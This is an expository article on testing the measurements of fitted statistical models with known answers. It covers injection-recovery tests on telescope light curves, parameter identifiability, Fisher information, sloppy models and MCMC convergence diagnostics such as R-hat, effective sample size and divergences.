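# Testing the measurements of fitted models with injected signals and known answers

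## What it means to test a fitted model against a known answer

A known-answer test runs a measurement method on a case where the tester already knows the true value, called the ground truth. The tester then compares the method's result with that value. Statisticians do this with simulated data. Astronomers add artificial signals to real telescope recordings, and AI researchers train a particular behaviour into a language model and see whether investigators can find it. Such tests matter because instruments measure few quantities of scientific interest directly. Researchers usually fit a model to their data and report one of its numbers, and the fit produces that number whether or not it is right.

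### The parts of a fitted model

A model here is a formula for how the data arose, with some numbers, called parameters, left open. Suppose a telescope records a star's brightness every few minutes. If a planet passes in front of the star (a transit), the brightness dips slightly for a few hours. A model of that record might have parameters for the depth, length and time of the dip, and several more for the instrument's slow drift and the star's own variation.

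The likelihood is the probability of recording exactly these brightnesses if the parameters had some particular values. The prior is a probability distribution over the parameters that the analyst sets before looking at the data. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the distribution over the parameters once the analyst has taken the data into account. With θ for the parameters and y for the data, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, write it as

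p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

The term p(y) is the probability of the data averaged over every possible setting of the parameters, and for most models of any size nobody can calculate that average exactly. A sampler is an algorithm that avoids this calculation by moving through the possible parameter values and visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so that a few thousand draws can approximate the whole distribution. To get a 90% interval for the depth of the dip, the analyst sorts the drawn depths and cuts off the lowest and highest 5%.

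The percentage attached to an interval of this kind can be tested. Stan's *Simulation-Based Calibration*, part of the documentation for a widely used fitting program, gives the example of 80% intervals, which should contain the true value 80% of the time. The share that actually contain it, over many repeated tests, is the coverage. A method is calibrated when its stated and actual coverage agree.

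### Why a good fit can hide a wrong number

In a model with many parameters, quite different parameter values can produce nearly the same predictions. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Bayesian workflow*. They simulated 1,000 noisy points from the sum of two decaying curves, a₁e^(−b₁x) + a₂e^(−b₂x). With decay rates of 0.1 and 2.0, the fit recovered all four curve parameters and the size of the noise. When they changed the rates to 0.1 and 0.2, the sampler failed to converge, even though they were still fitting the model that had produced the data. Over the range of the data, a single curve, 1.8e^(−0.135x), differs from the true sum by at most about 2%, while the noise on each point was around 20%, so the fit alone would give little reason to believe there were two processes.

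The whole posterior is also too large to inspect. Twenty parameters with ten values each make 10²⁰ combinations. *Principled Bayesian workflow*, a tutorial on building such models, treats the full model as too big to reason about all at once and recommends low-dimensional summaries. In practice, people often plot one or two parameters at a time, and a trade-off among five parameters may not appear in any of those plots.

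Goodness of fit is weak evidence about a parameter because it compares predicted data with recorded data, so it constrains the parameter only as far as changing the parameter changes the predictions. This matters a great deal when the parameter is the measurement, though it may not matter if the only aim is prediction.

Agreement between repeated fits also gives only limited reassurance. rOpenSci's *Parameter recovery*, a worked test of software for tracking epidemics, simulates three pathogens that displace one another over 120 days and fits the same data twice with different random seeds. On day 60, the first pathogen's true share of cases was 0.131. The two fits averaged 0.101 and differed by only about 1%. The tutorial counts a spread below 5% as a sign of robust recovery, which seems generous when the average estimate is 23% too low. Some of that shortfall may be chance variation in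 the single simulated epidemic. A new seed changes only the sampler's random choices, so any error from the data, the model or the code will appear in both fits.

### A dip of 100 that comes back as 85

The simplest remedy is an injection-recovery test, in which an analyst adds a signal of known size to the data and checks how much of it the analysis recovers. For example, an analyst lowers a few hours of a star's brightness record by 100 parts per million (0.01%) and runs the full analysis, including a filter that removes slow drifts. The fit returns a depth of 85 parts per million because the filter removed 15% of the dip along with the drift. If a real dip in the same record also comes out at 85, dividing by 0.85 corrects it to 100.

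The correction matters because a transit's depth is roughly the square of the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's. An uncorrected depth of 85 therefore makes the planet's radius 8% too small and, for a given mass, its density 28% too high. Losses of this size occur in practice. For the Kepler space telescope, *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) gives a mean recovered depth of 87.3% of the injected depth.

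However, the analyst can apply the factor to a real dip only if the loss is systematic and proportional to the dip's depth. One injection may have landed on a patch of noise that made it shallower, so the analyst has to repeat the injection at many places in the record and include the scatter of the results in the corrected uncertainty. A single injection also cannot distinguish a filter that removes 15% of every dip from one that removes 15 parts per million of every dip. If a real dip measures 425 parts per million, its true depth is 500 in the first case and 440 in the second. Injections at several depths would distinguish the two cases.

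A dip's duration matters as much as its depth. In a search for planets orbiting pairs of stars, *Finding Circumbinary Planets* (2026) found that the filtering kept most of the signal from dips lasting up to 0.7 days but removed a significant share of the signal from longer ones. A factor measured on three-hour dips would not have worked for a dip lasting a day.

The injected dip must then go through the same steps as the real one, from the start. *EVEREST* (2016), which describes software for cleaning data from Kepler's second mission, K2, reports that the software made dips up to about 10% shallower when it was not given their locations. When the analyst masked a dip, so that the cleaning step ignored those hours, the software recovered its depth without bias. Correcting a masked real dip for the loss measured on unmasked injections would therefore add an error.

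The test must also check that the dip the fit finds is the one that was injected. *Sensitivity to Sub-Io-sized Exosatellite Transits in the MIRI LRS Lightcurve* (2025) describes 1,800 injections into one recording. For the shallowest injected dips, the fit tended to get stuck on two features already in the data, near 3.8 and 4.4 hours, and returned those whether or not it had found the injected dip. The test counted a recovery only if the fitted time fell within three minutes of the true one, but a fit stuck on one of these features can still meet that rule by accident if the injection lands near it.

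A good noise score doesn't rule out such losses, because a cleaning method can improve its score by making a planet's transit shallower. *An update to the EVEREST K2 pipeline* (2017) points out that even a slightly shallower transit can greatly lower the measured noise of the record.

Measurements of the planet 55 Cancri e show how much a planet's inferred composition can depend on the measured depth of its transit. Winn, Matthews and colleagues (2011), in the first version of *A Super-Earth Transiting a Naked-Eye Star*, subtracted periodic artefacts from the MOST satellite's data before fitting the transit. They argued that this would barely affect the signal, because the satellite circles the Earth far more often than the planet circles its star. They found a radius of 1.63 Earth radii, which implied a planet of rock and iron. A second team, using the Spitzer telescope, found a radius 30%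 larger, and a revised MOST analysis then agreed with them, as *Detection of a transit of the super-Earth 55 Cnc e* (2011) recounts. Gillon, Demory and colleagues (2011), in *Improved precision on the radius of the nearby super-Earth 55 Cnc e*, returned to the raw MOST data and fitted the instrument's effects and the transit together to avoid bias from cleaning the data first. They found 2.04 Earth radii, and their combined analysis with the Spitzer data pointed to a planet with a thick envelope of water or gas. Injecting a transit of known depth into the raw data, then cleaning and fitting the data in the same way, can measure the loss of signal that the argument from orbital periods only gave reason to expect would be small.

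### Four sources of error

The lost 15% is a processing error. A measurement can also go wrong because the data cannot determine the quantity, the computation is faulty, or the model does not describe the world. Each kind of error needs its own test, and a method can pass one and badly fail another.

Statisticians call a parameter nonidentified when the data cannot single out one value for it. Fitting the model to data simulated from it will usually expose the problem, because the posterior for that parameter stays about as wide as the prior or the sampler moves between different answers. This can look like a fault in the computation, and *Statistical Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath, 2025) lists nonidentified models alongside programming errors as ways for computation to fail. The two decaying curves suggest how to tell these problems apart. The same code recovered every parameter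 when the decay rates were far apart, so the code was probably sound and the data could not identify the parameters when the rates were close.

Faulty computation includes bugs, samplers that miss part of the posterior, and approximations that are too rough. Samplers come with diagnostics, but ArviZ's chapter *Simulation-based calibration checking* notes that these don't show the direction or size of the bias. Gelman and colleagues warn that diagnostics also can't catch a program that runs perfectly but encodes a different model from the one its author intended. Simulated data can expose this mistake, though a single simulation reveals only gross errors, since even a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. With hundreds of simulations, the analyst can compare stated with actual coverage, or use the more sensitive rank tests, which look at where each true value falls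 among the sampler's draws. But Bürkner and colleagues explain that if the true values come from the prior, a method that ignores the data and returns the prior passes a basic version of this test. Calibrated intervals can therefore still be too wide to be useful.

A mismatch between the model and the process that produced the data is called misspecification. Data simulated from the fitted model cannot reveal it, because the model is true for those data by construction. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026) calls success in such a test a best-case baseline. Failure is more informative, since a method that cannot recover the truth under ideal conditions is unlikely to recover it under real ones. To learn about misspecification, the analyst has to simulate from one model and fit another. Gelman and colleagues did this with imaginary exam results in which a teaching programme added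 exactly 10 points to a student's final score. Weaker students were more likely to receive the programme, and the true relation between midterm and final scores was curved. A straight-line regression estimated the effect at 7.3 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is three standard errors too low, and an analyst could not have detected this from the stated uncertainty. Such experiments cover only the mismatches that somebody thought to simulate, so analysts also compare the fitted model's predictions with the real data. That comparison can show that a model is wrong, but it is subject to the limits of goodness of fit already described.

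To test for errors caused by processing, the analyst injects a signal before the first processing step. Adding it to data that have already been cleaned would not show what the cleaning removes. Processing can also create signals, so the analyst also needs a negative control, which is data known to contain no signal, put through the same analysis to measure how often it detects one.

### Where known answers come from

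Testers know the most about fully simulated data because they chose every parameter and the noise. They can repeat the test thousands of times and check the intervals as well as the estimates, but the data are only as realistic as the simulator.

Adding an artificial signal to real data preserves the real noise, the instrument's faults and anything else a simulation might omit. However, the tester knows only the part that was added. In a planet search, for example, the data may already contain the signal of an undiscovered planet. The analyst also usually generates the artificial signal from the same formula that the fit assumes, so the test can reveal a wrong model of the noise much more readily than a wrong model of the signal.

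Some quantities can be calculated exactly. For example, theory gives the exact value of a complexity measure for certain small neural networks. Researchers can run an estimator on those networks and compare its results with the exact values, without using a simulator or an artificial signal. But exact results tend to exist only for simple cases, and the estimator may behave differently on the large networks where people want to use it.

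Researchers can also build a known answer into an AI system. They can construct a network out of known parts, or train a language model to have a hidden goal or a false belief, and then test whether an inspection method finds what they built in. They are less certain of what they planted than when they create a dip in a light curve by subtracting 100 parts per million. Training may produce a behaviour that is weaker or broader than they intended, or a side effect that is easier to detect than the behaviour itself, so they have to check what they planted before using it as ground truth.

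## Theory of what data can determine

No fit can determine a parameter if changing it leaves the predicted data the same. Such a parameter is structurally unidentifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help. A parameter is practically unidentifiable if it affects the predictions too weakly to show through the noise in the data at hand. More or better data will eventually fix this. An analyst who mistakes a structural problem for a practical one can waste a lot of money on repeated measurements.

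*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact definition of identifiability. Each parameter setting θ implies a probability distribution P_θ over possible data. The model is identifiable if different settings always imply different distributions. If two settings imply the same distribution, no data set can favour one over the other. Identifiability can also be local, meaning that no nearby setting implies the same distribution, although a distant one may.

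The structural concept goes back to *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), in which Bellman and Åström asked how much an experimenter can learn about a system's internal structure by measuring its inputs and outputs. In *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (2009), Raue, Kreutz and colleagues remarked that the literature defined practical identifiability less clearly, and proposed their own definition. They call a parameter practically unidentifiable if it has a single best-fitting value but its likelihood-based confidence interval is infinite in at least one direction. Not everyone adopted this definition, and *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) still describes the field as lacking an accepted one. A finite interval is a weak requirement for a measurement, since an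 interval from 0.001 to 1,000 would meet it. In *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026), Wang and Hao give a Bayesian definition that also requires the interval to be narrower than a tolerance set by the analyst, which seems closer to what someone using the measurement needs.

### When only a product is measurable

Suppose an instrument's reading is y = a·b·x + noise, where x is a known setting, a is the strength of a source and b is the sensitivity of the detector. The analyst wants a. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the misfit between model and data is

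χ²(a, b) = Σ (yᵢ − a·b·xᵢ)² / σ²,

and the likelihood is proportional to e^(−χ²/2). Since a and b enter only as a product, the data can determine only ab. If the truth is a = 2 and b = 3, then a = 1 with b = 6 fits just as well, and so does a = 60 with b = 0.1. Over the plane of a and b, the likelihood has a ridge of constant height along the curve where ab equals the best-fitting slope.

A tester could simulate 200 such data sets, each with its own a and b, and plot the recovered values against the true ones. The points for ab would lie close to the diagonal. The plot for a would be useless, because the recovered a depends on where the fitting program started or how it chooses among equally good fits.

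When the data determine only the slope, ab, a plot of recovered against true values of a can still look encouraging. Suppose the program always returns a and b both equal to the square root of the slope, and the tester drew the true a and b independently with the same spread on a logarithmic scale. Without noise, the logarithms of the true and recovered a then have a correlation of 0.71, because a large a tends to make a large product. The tester can expose the problem by varying a while holding ab fixed, since the recovered a will then stay constant. To measure a, the analyst needs a different kind of data, such as a separate calibration of the detector.

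### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix lets an analyst look for such problems by calculation. Let V be a table with one row per data point and one column per parameter, in which each entry is the rate at which that predicted point changes with that parameter. For normal noise, the matrix is

I = VᵀV / σ².

With plenty of data, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the parameter estimates. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much information the data contain about the parameters along that direction. The standard error along it is roughly 1/√λ, so a tiny eigenvalue means a large uncertainty. If an eigenvalue is zero, a small step in that direction leaves, to a first approximation, every prediction unchanged.

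For the product model, the matrix is Σxᵢ²/σ² times

[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ]

The determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. A small step along its eigenvector, (a, −b), raises a by some percentage and lowers b by the same percentage. Rothenberg proved in *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971) that, under weak regularity conditions, a model is locally identifiable exactly when this matrix has no zero eigenvalue.

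### Two decay rates that are nearly equal

Gelman and colleagues' two decaying curves are a practical problem of this kind. The sampler could not recover their parameters when the rates were close. Preston and colleagues use a simpler version, e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t). Swapping the rates gives the same curve, so the analyst has to add a rule such as θ₁ > θ₂. With that rule, noise-free data would determine both rates.

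A short calculation shows why real data may not. Write the rates as m + d and m − d. Their sum is then

2e^(−mt) cosh(dt) ≈ 2e^(−mt) (1 + d²t²/2).

The gap between the rates affects the curve only through d², which is very small when d is small. With rates of 1.0 and 1.1, the curve starts at a height of 2 and never differs by more than about 0.0012 from the curve for two equal rates of 1.05. If each reading has noise of 1% of the starting height, a hundred readings spread over the first five units of time would determine the average rate to within about 2%, but they would be compatible with any gap from zero to about 0.3, when the true gap is 0.1. At that noise level, the experimenter would need roughly 9,000 readings to have an even chance of ruling out equal rates at the 95% level. Halving the gap would multiply that number by 16.

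If the rates are exactly equal, the two columns of V are identical and the matrix has a zero eigenvalue, even though perfect data would still identify that point uniquely. Rothenberg's regularity conditions exclude such cases. Wang and Hao prove that the error in an estimate can then grow with the square root of the noise in the data, so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 reduces the error in the gap between the rates by only a factor of 10.

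### Profile likelihood

The Fisher matrix describes the likelihood only very near one point, but a profile likelihood covers a wider range. The analyst fixes one parameter at some value, refits all the others, and records the lowest χ², then repeats this for other values of the fixed parameter. An approximate 95% confidence interval contains every value whose recorded χ² is within 3.84 of the overall minimum.

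In the product model, the profile of a is flat because, for any fixed value of a, refitting b gives the same product. A flat profile indicates that the parameter is structurally unidentifiable. If a parameter is only practically unidentifiable, its profile has a minimum but levels off below the threshold on at least one side. The profile of an identifiable parameter crosses the threshold on both sides.

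Raue and colleagues tried this on a model of a signalling pathway in cells, in which a protein called STAT enters the nucleus. Four parameters had flat profiles, including the protein's initial concentration and two factors that scaled the measurements. Because the data were in arbitrary units, they determined only the product of the initial concentration and each scale factor, which is the product problem in a real application. The rate at which the protein entered the nucleus had only a practical problem. An interval based on the curvature at the best fit ended at about 1.4 in the model's units, but the profile gave no upper limit, so the data did not support that bound.

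The team also used the profiles to choose new measurements. In a simulation, they added a measurement of the initial concentration, accurate to 10%, and a measurement of how much of the protein had formed pairs. The single concentration measurement removed the structural problem for all four parameters, though one of them still had an unbounded interval.

*On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) shows that curvature-based intervals can be too wide or too narrow, and recommends profiles instead. That advice seems right for models that take little compute to fit. But a profile requires many refits, any of which can get stuck at a poor solution, and the threshold of 3.84 comes from a large-sample approximation. Wang and Hao caution that this approximation may be unreliable when there are many other parameters relative to the data.

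### Sloppy models

In many large models, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix spread evenly over many powers of ten. Physicists call these models sloppy. The data determine a few "stiff" combinations of parameters well and the many "sloppy" ones poorly. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* and found this pattern in every one. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the region of well-fitting parameters was over a thousand times longer in one direction than in another.

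One of the 17 was a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters that an earlier team had fitted to 68 data points. After the fit, the 95% interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made usefully precise predictions about how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should focus on predictions rather than parameters. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) adds the condition that the predictions must depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. Precise predictions are little help to someone who built the model to measure one of its parameters.

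But the parameters of a sloppy model can still be measurable. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, analysed six sloppy models and found all six at least locally structurally identifiable. Sloppiness is a ratio of eigenvalues, whereas the uncertainty in a parameter depends on their sizes. If two combinations of parameters have standard errors of 0.001% and 1%, their eigenvalues differ by a factor of a million, but both combinations are well measured. The eigenvalues also depend on arbitrary choices. Transtrum and colleagues point out that changing the unit of a rate from hertz to kilohertz changes the eigenvalues but not the model's predictions. Researchers often use logarithms of the parameters to avoid this dependence on units.

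Still, Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that most of the models would have many parameters with uncertainties above 100%, even if each model were exactly right and the experimenter had 100 data points per parameter, each accurate to 10%. A sloppy spectrum is a good reason to check the parameter that matters, for example with a profile.

### How a prior can hide the problem

A Bayesian analysis of the product model can return a well-defined interval for a. If the analyst gives a and b independent priors, each with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale, and the data show that ab is 6 with negligible error, the 90% posterior interval for a runs from 1.4 to 4.4. If the prior for b had a median of 5 instead, the same data would give an interval from 0.61 to 1.96, which just excludes the true value of 2. The data do not favour either interval, because they determine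 only the product ab.

Comparing the posterior with the prior is a useful check, but it can mislead here. On the log scale, the posterior for a is only 71% as wide as its prior, but the data narrowed it only in combination with the analyst's assumptions about b. Simulating larger and larger data sets is more revealing. The interval for ab keeps shrinking, while the interval for a stops at 71% of its prior width.

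Limits on the allowed values can have a similar effect because, as Wang and Hao note, a bounded prior makes every posterior interval finite. In *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012), Raue, Kreutz and colleagues give an example from a model of the hormone erythropoietin and its receptor. To make sampling possible, they restricted each parameter to values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵, with equal prior weight for each power of ten. The best-fitting rate at which cells take in unbound receptors was about 10^(−1.8), but most of the sampler's draws were above 1, because the likelihood had a plateau there that covered a wide range of allowed values. When they added more data, the posterior settled close to the original best fit. The earlier draws had mostly reflected the width of the plateau and the limit set on it.

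Priors that contain real information are still appropriate. If someone has calibrated the detector, a narrow prior on b is the right way to use that result, and the interval for a is a legitimate measurement. But the interval is no more reliable than the calibration, and anyone reporting it should say that the calibration, not the new data, separated a from b.

### Symmetries of neural networks

Neural networks contain the product problem many times over. Consider a small network with one input x and one layer of hidden units:

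f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼx + cⱼ).

The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive k, max(0, kz) = k·max(0, z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weight wⱼ and offset cⱼ by k and dividing its outgoing weight vⱼ by k therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. For example, incoming and outgoing weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6 with half the offset. Each hidden unit therefore has a ridge of parameter values that give the same output, which contributes a zero eigenvalue to the Fisher matrix.

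The order of the hidden units is also arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their weights does not change the network's output. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Like the swapped decay rates, these alternatives are separate points rather than a continuous ridge, so the Fisher matrix does not reveal them.

Input and output data therefore cannot determine any individual weight, but they can determine some functions of the weights. In this network, each unit bends the output at x = −cⱼ/wⱼ, where the slope changes by vⱼ|wⱼ|. Rescaling changes neither quantity. If no two units bend the output at the same place, the network's input-output function determines the location and slope change of every bend, but not which numbered unit produces it.

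Someone with a copy of a trained network can read each weight exactly, but the task and the training data may not determine that weight's value. A common training method penalises the squares of the weights. If a unit has no offset and its two weights must multiply to 6, the penalty favours making both equal to √6, or about 2.45. That choice comes from the penalty, much as the interval for a came from the prior. Similarly, benchmark results don't fully determine the ability scores fitted to them, since adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty can leave the predictions unchanged.

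### Hidden causes that independence cannot identify

Independent component analysis tries to recover hidden sources from recordings that mix them, such as separate voices from several microphones, by assuming that the sources are statistically independent. This assumption is enough to recover the sources, apart from their order, sign and scale, if each recording is a weighted sum of the sources, there are at least as many recordings as sources, and at most one source has a normal distribution.

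Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this uniqueness disappears if the mixing can be an arbitrary nonlinear function. If we stretch each of two independent sources separately until it has a standard normal distribution, their joint distribution is a round cloud. We can then rotate every point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This doesn't change the joint distribution, so the two new coordinates are also independent and normal, but each one mixes both of the original sources. A suitably changed mixing function turns the new coordinates into the same recordings. Since there are endless ways to choose the angle, there are endless sets of "independent components", and even unlimited data cannot distinguish the true ones.

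Extra assumptions can restore uniqueness. Researchers can restrict the mixing function, in the strictest case to a weighted sum. Or they can use another recorded variable, such as the time or a label. They then assume that the sources are independent at each value of this variable and that their distributions change enough between values. This helps because a rotation that preserves independence in one stretch of time will usually destroy it in another, where one source is louder than the other and the cloud of points is no longer round. With enough variation and some further technical conditions, researchers can recover the sources, though their order remains unknown and the scale of each may be separately distorted. A related difficulty arises when several explanations of a network's internal workings fit its behaviour equally well.

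### What a recovery test adds

For a large model, an analyst may be unable to prove identifiability or even calculate the Fisher matrix, but can still run a recovery test on simulated data. Preston and colleagues recommend this because it tests the fitting algorithm and practical identifiability together, with realistic noise and sample size. When the test fails, profiles or larger simulated data sets can help show whether the algorithm is weak or the data contain too little information.

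A successful test can also mislead. If the tester starts the fit of the product model at the true a and b, the program will stay close to them, and a will seem measurable. Fits should start from many places, none chosen using the true values.

The choice of test values also limits what a test can show. Preston and colleagues give the example of f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ. Suppose an instrument measures f with an error of 0.01. At θ = 0.5, the measurement is near 3 and determines θ to within about 0.5%. At θ = 100, the measurement is 1.01 ± 0.01, which is compatible with any θ from 50 to infinity. A tester who tried a thousand values between 0.2 and 1 would see almost perfect recovery and learn nothing about how the method behaves at 100. Drawing test values from the whole plausible range makes such failures much easier to find, but a finite test can still miss a small region where recovery fails. Only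 a mathematical argument that covers every value in the range can rule that out.

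## What a sampler's own output can show

A recovery test can fail because the data cannot determine a parameter or because the sampler did not draw from the posterior. Analysts can look for sampler problems by examining the draws, without knowing any true answer. Statisticians developed most of these checks for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of samplers that move through the possible parameter values one step at a time.

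### How Markov chain Monte Carlo works

The simplest such sampler starts at some setting of the parameters. At each step it picks a nearby setting at random and calculates the prior times the likelihood at both settings. If the product is higher at the proposed setting, the sampler moves there. If it is lower, the sampler moves with a probability equal to the proposed setting's product divided by the current one's, and otherwise stays and records the current setting again. For example, if the product is 0.4 at the current setting and 0.1 at the proposed one, the sampler moves a quarter of the time.

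The average that nobody can calculate, p(y), cancels out of the ratio, so the sampler never needs it. The rule also keeps the proportions right. Once a chain visits the first setting four times as often as the second, it moves between them equally often in each direction, because it accepts every proposal to move from the second to the first and only a quarter of those to move from the first to the second.

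If the chain can reach every region, the share of draws in each region approaches that region's posterior probability as the chain gets longer. However, *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) warns that finite chains rarely come with strong guarantees. The first draws depend on the starting point, so analysts discard them as "warm-up". Each later draw still tends to resemble the one before it.

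### Comparing chains with R-hat

In 1992, Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed running several chains from widely separated starting points and checking whether they agree. For each parameter, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. With N draws per chain,

R̂ = √[ ((N − 1)W/N + V) / W ].

The numerator estimates the parameter's variance across all the chains, and W is the variance within a typical chain. If the chains have all sampled the same distribution, V is close to zero and R̂ (R-hat) is close to 1.

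Suppose two long chains have means of 0 and 1, each with a variance of 1. Their overall mean is 0.5, so V = (0.5² + 0.5²)/(2 − 1) = 0.5. Since (N − 1)/N is almost 1, R-hat is √1.5, or about 1.22. The usual limit was once 1.1, and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still gives it as typical. Two long chains could meet that limit with means 0.65 standard deviations apart.

Comparing means misses several kinds of failure. If one chain drifts upward while another drifts downward over the same range, their means can match even though neither has settled. Since 2013, the standard remedy has been to cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives an example in which R-hat is 1 for whole chains and 1.56 for half-chains. Splitting can also lower R-hat. In the worked example, the half-chains have means of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which have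 a variance of one third, so R-hat falls to 1.15.

Vehtari and colleagues showed that even the split version of R-hat missed other problems. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one with a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails. R-hat was well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. It also missed a chain that they had shifted by two units when the distribution's tails were so heavy that its variance was infinite.

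Their version replaces each draw with its rank among the draws from all the chains, then converts the ranks to values from a normal distribution, so that a few extreme draws cannot dominate the variance. It calculates R-hat a second time using the draws' distances from the overall median. A chain with too little spread has smaller distances on average, so the problem appears as a difference in means. The analyst reports the larger of the two values. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) calculates R-hat at different quantiles of the distribution, which catches some failures that other versions miss.

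Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and requiring an R-hat below 1.01, because they had seen R-hat dip below 1.1 well before the chains converged. In the two-chain case, the stricter limit allows the means to differ by only 0.2 standard deviations. The limit should apply to every parameter. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026) applied it to a model of how mixtures of environmental exposures affect health. For one group of parameters, the median diagnostics were acceptable, but in many analyses at least one parameter in the group failed.

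### Effective sample size and Monte Carlo error

Because successive draws resemble each other, 4,000 of them usually contain less information than 4,000 independent draws would. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would estimate the posterior mean equally precisely. For M chains of N draws, with ρₜ for the correlation between draws t steps apart,

ESS = MN / (1 + 2Σρₜ).

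If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the correlations sum to 9. The effective sample size is the number of draws divided by one plus twice that sum, which is 19 here. The 4,000 draws therefore estimate a mean about as precisely as 210 independent draws would.

The Monte Carlo standard error is the uncertainty that comes from having a finite number of draws. For the posterior mean, it is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS, so an ESS of 400 makes it 5% of the posterior standard deviation. Running the sampler longer reduces this error but does not narrow the posterior, whose width depends on the data and the prior.

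The ends of an interval are harder to estimate than its middle. For a normal posterior and 400 effective draws, the standard error at each end of a 90% interval is about 11% of the posterior standard deviation, twice as large as for the mean. The sampler may also move more slowly in the tails. Vehtari and colleagues therefore calculate a separate "tail" ESS, the smaller of the values at the 5% and 95% quantiles, and recommend that both it and the ordinary ESS exceed 400. They chose 400 because R-hat depends on reliable estimates of variance. They judged that these require about 50 effective draws per half-chain, and four chains have eight halves.

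### Divergences and Neal's funnel

With many parameters, random proposals become inefficient, since most of them lead away from the small region where the posterior is high. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Stan's default method, chooses its proposals by simulating a ball that rolls without friction over a surface. The surface's height is minus the logarithm of the posterior, so it is low where the posterior is high. At each iteration, the sampler gives the ball a random push, follows its path in short steps, and proposes where it ends up. An exact path would keep the ball's total energy constant, and the sampler would accept every proposal. Steps of finite length introduce some error, which the sampler corrects by rejecting some proposals. If the energy error becomes very large, the software reports a divergence.

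The statistician Radford Neal devised a distribution, now known as Neal's funnel, that causes this failure. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) uses a version in its experiments in which a parameter y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Nine other parameters have mean 0 and standard deviation e^(y/2), which is about 20 when y is 6 and about 0.05 when y is −6. Plotted against y, the distribution has a wide mouth that narrows to a thin neck.

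In the neck, the surface is a valley with very steep sides. Suppose the sampler uses a step of 0.5, which works well near y = 0, where the other parameters have a standard deviation of 1. At y = −6, the first step carries the ball about ten standard deviations across the valley. It lands high on the far side, the slope pushes it back even farther, and within a few steps the energy error is huge. For a normal distribution, the usual stepping method becomes unstable when the step is longer than two standard deviations. Here, that happens when y is below about −2.8, a region that holds 18% of the probability.

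The chains therefore seldom explore the neck, and a chain that enters it can get stuck because the sampler rejects proposal after proposal. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida point out in *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) that a chain confined to the mouth may look well mixed on a plot of its draws. Divergences are useful because they tend to cluster near the region the sampler cannot handle.

Funnels are common in hierarchical models, which estimate the effects in several groups and the spread between groups. A standard example estimates the effect of a coaching programme in each of eight schools. When the spread between schools is near zero, all eight effects must lie very close to their average, which creates the funnel's neck. Vehtari and colleagues fitted this model with cautious sampler settings and still saw many divergences. For the spread between schools, the 4,000 draws had an ESS of only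 67. One chain missed the smallest values and another got stuck among them. Estimates from chains that miss the neck would exaggerate how much the schools differ.

The solution is to rewrite the model. In the funnel, the analyst replaces each of the nine parameters with e^(y/2)·z, where z has a standard normal distribution whatever the value of y. The sampler then moves through y and the z's, where the surface has no narrow neck, so one step size works everywhere. The program calculates the original parameters afterwards, and their distribution is unchanged. When Vehtari and colleagues rewrote the schools model this way, the divergences disappeared and every parameter met the limits for R-hat and ESS.

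However, this works best when each group has little data. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida explain that informative data make the rewritten parameters depend on each other again, so the funnel returns in the new coordinates. The original form is then often better.

### When every chain misses the same peak

Suppose the posterior for a parameter has two normal peaks of equal weight, at −10 and +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst starts all four chains at +10. A chain moving in small steps would have to cross zero to reach the other peak, but the posterior there is about 4 × 10⁻²² times as high as at the peaks, so in practice no chain will cross.

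Every chain then has a mean near 10 and a variance near 1, so V is almost zero and R-hat is close to 1. With an ESS of 5,000, the reported Monte Carlo error of the mean is 0.014. The true posterior mean is 0, so the estimate is wrong by 10. The reported 90% interval, from 8.4 to 11.6, contains only 45% of the posterior probability.

Matsui Smola ran an experiment like this with ten parameters and two peaks 16 standard deviations apart. Four chains of 20,000 steps started at the same peak and never left it. In 30 repetitions, the highest R-hat was 1.0023 and the lowest ESS was 4,858, so every run passed the usual checks while missing half the distribution.

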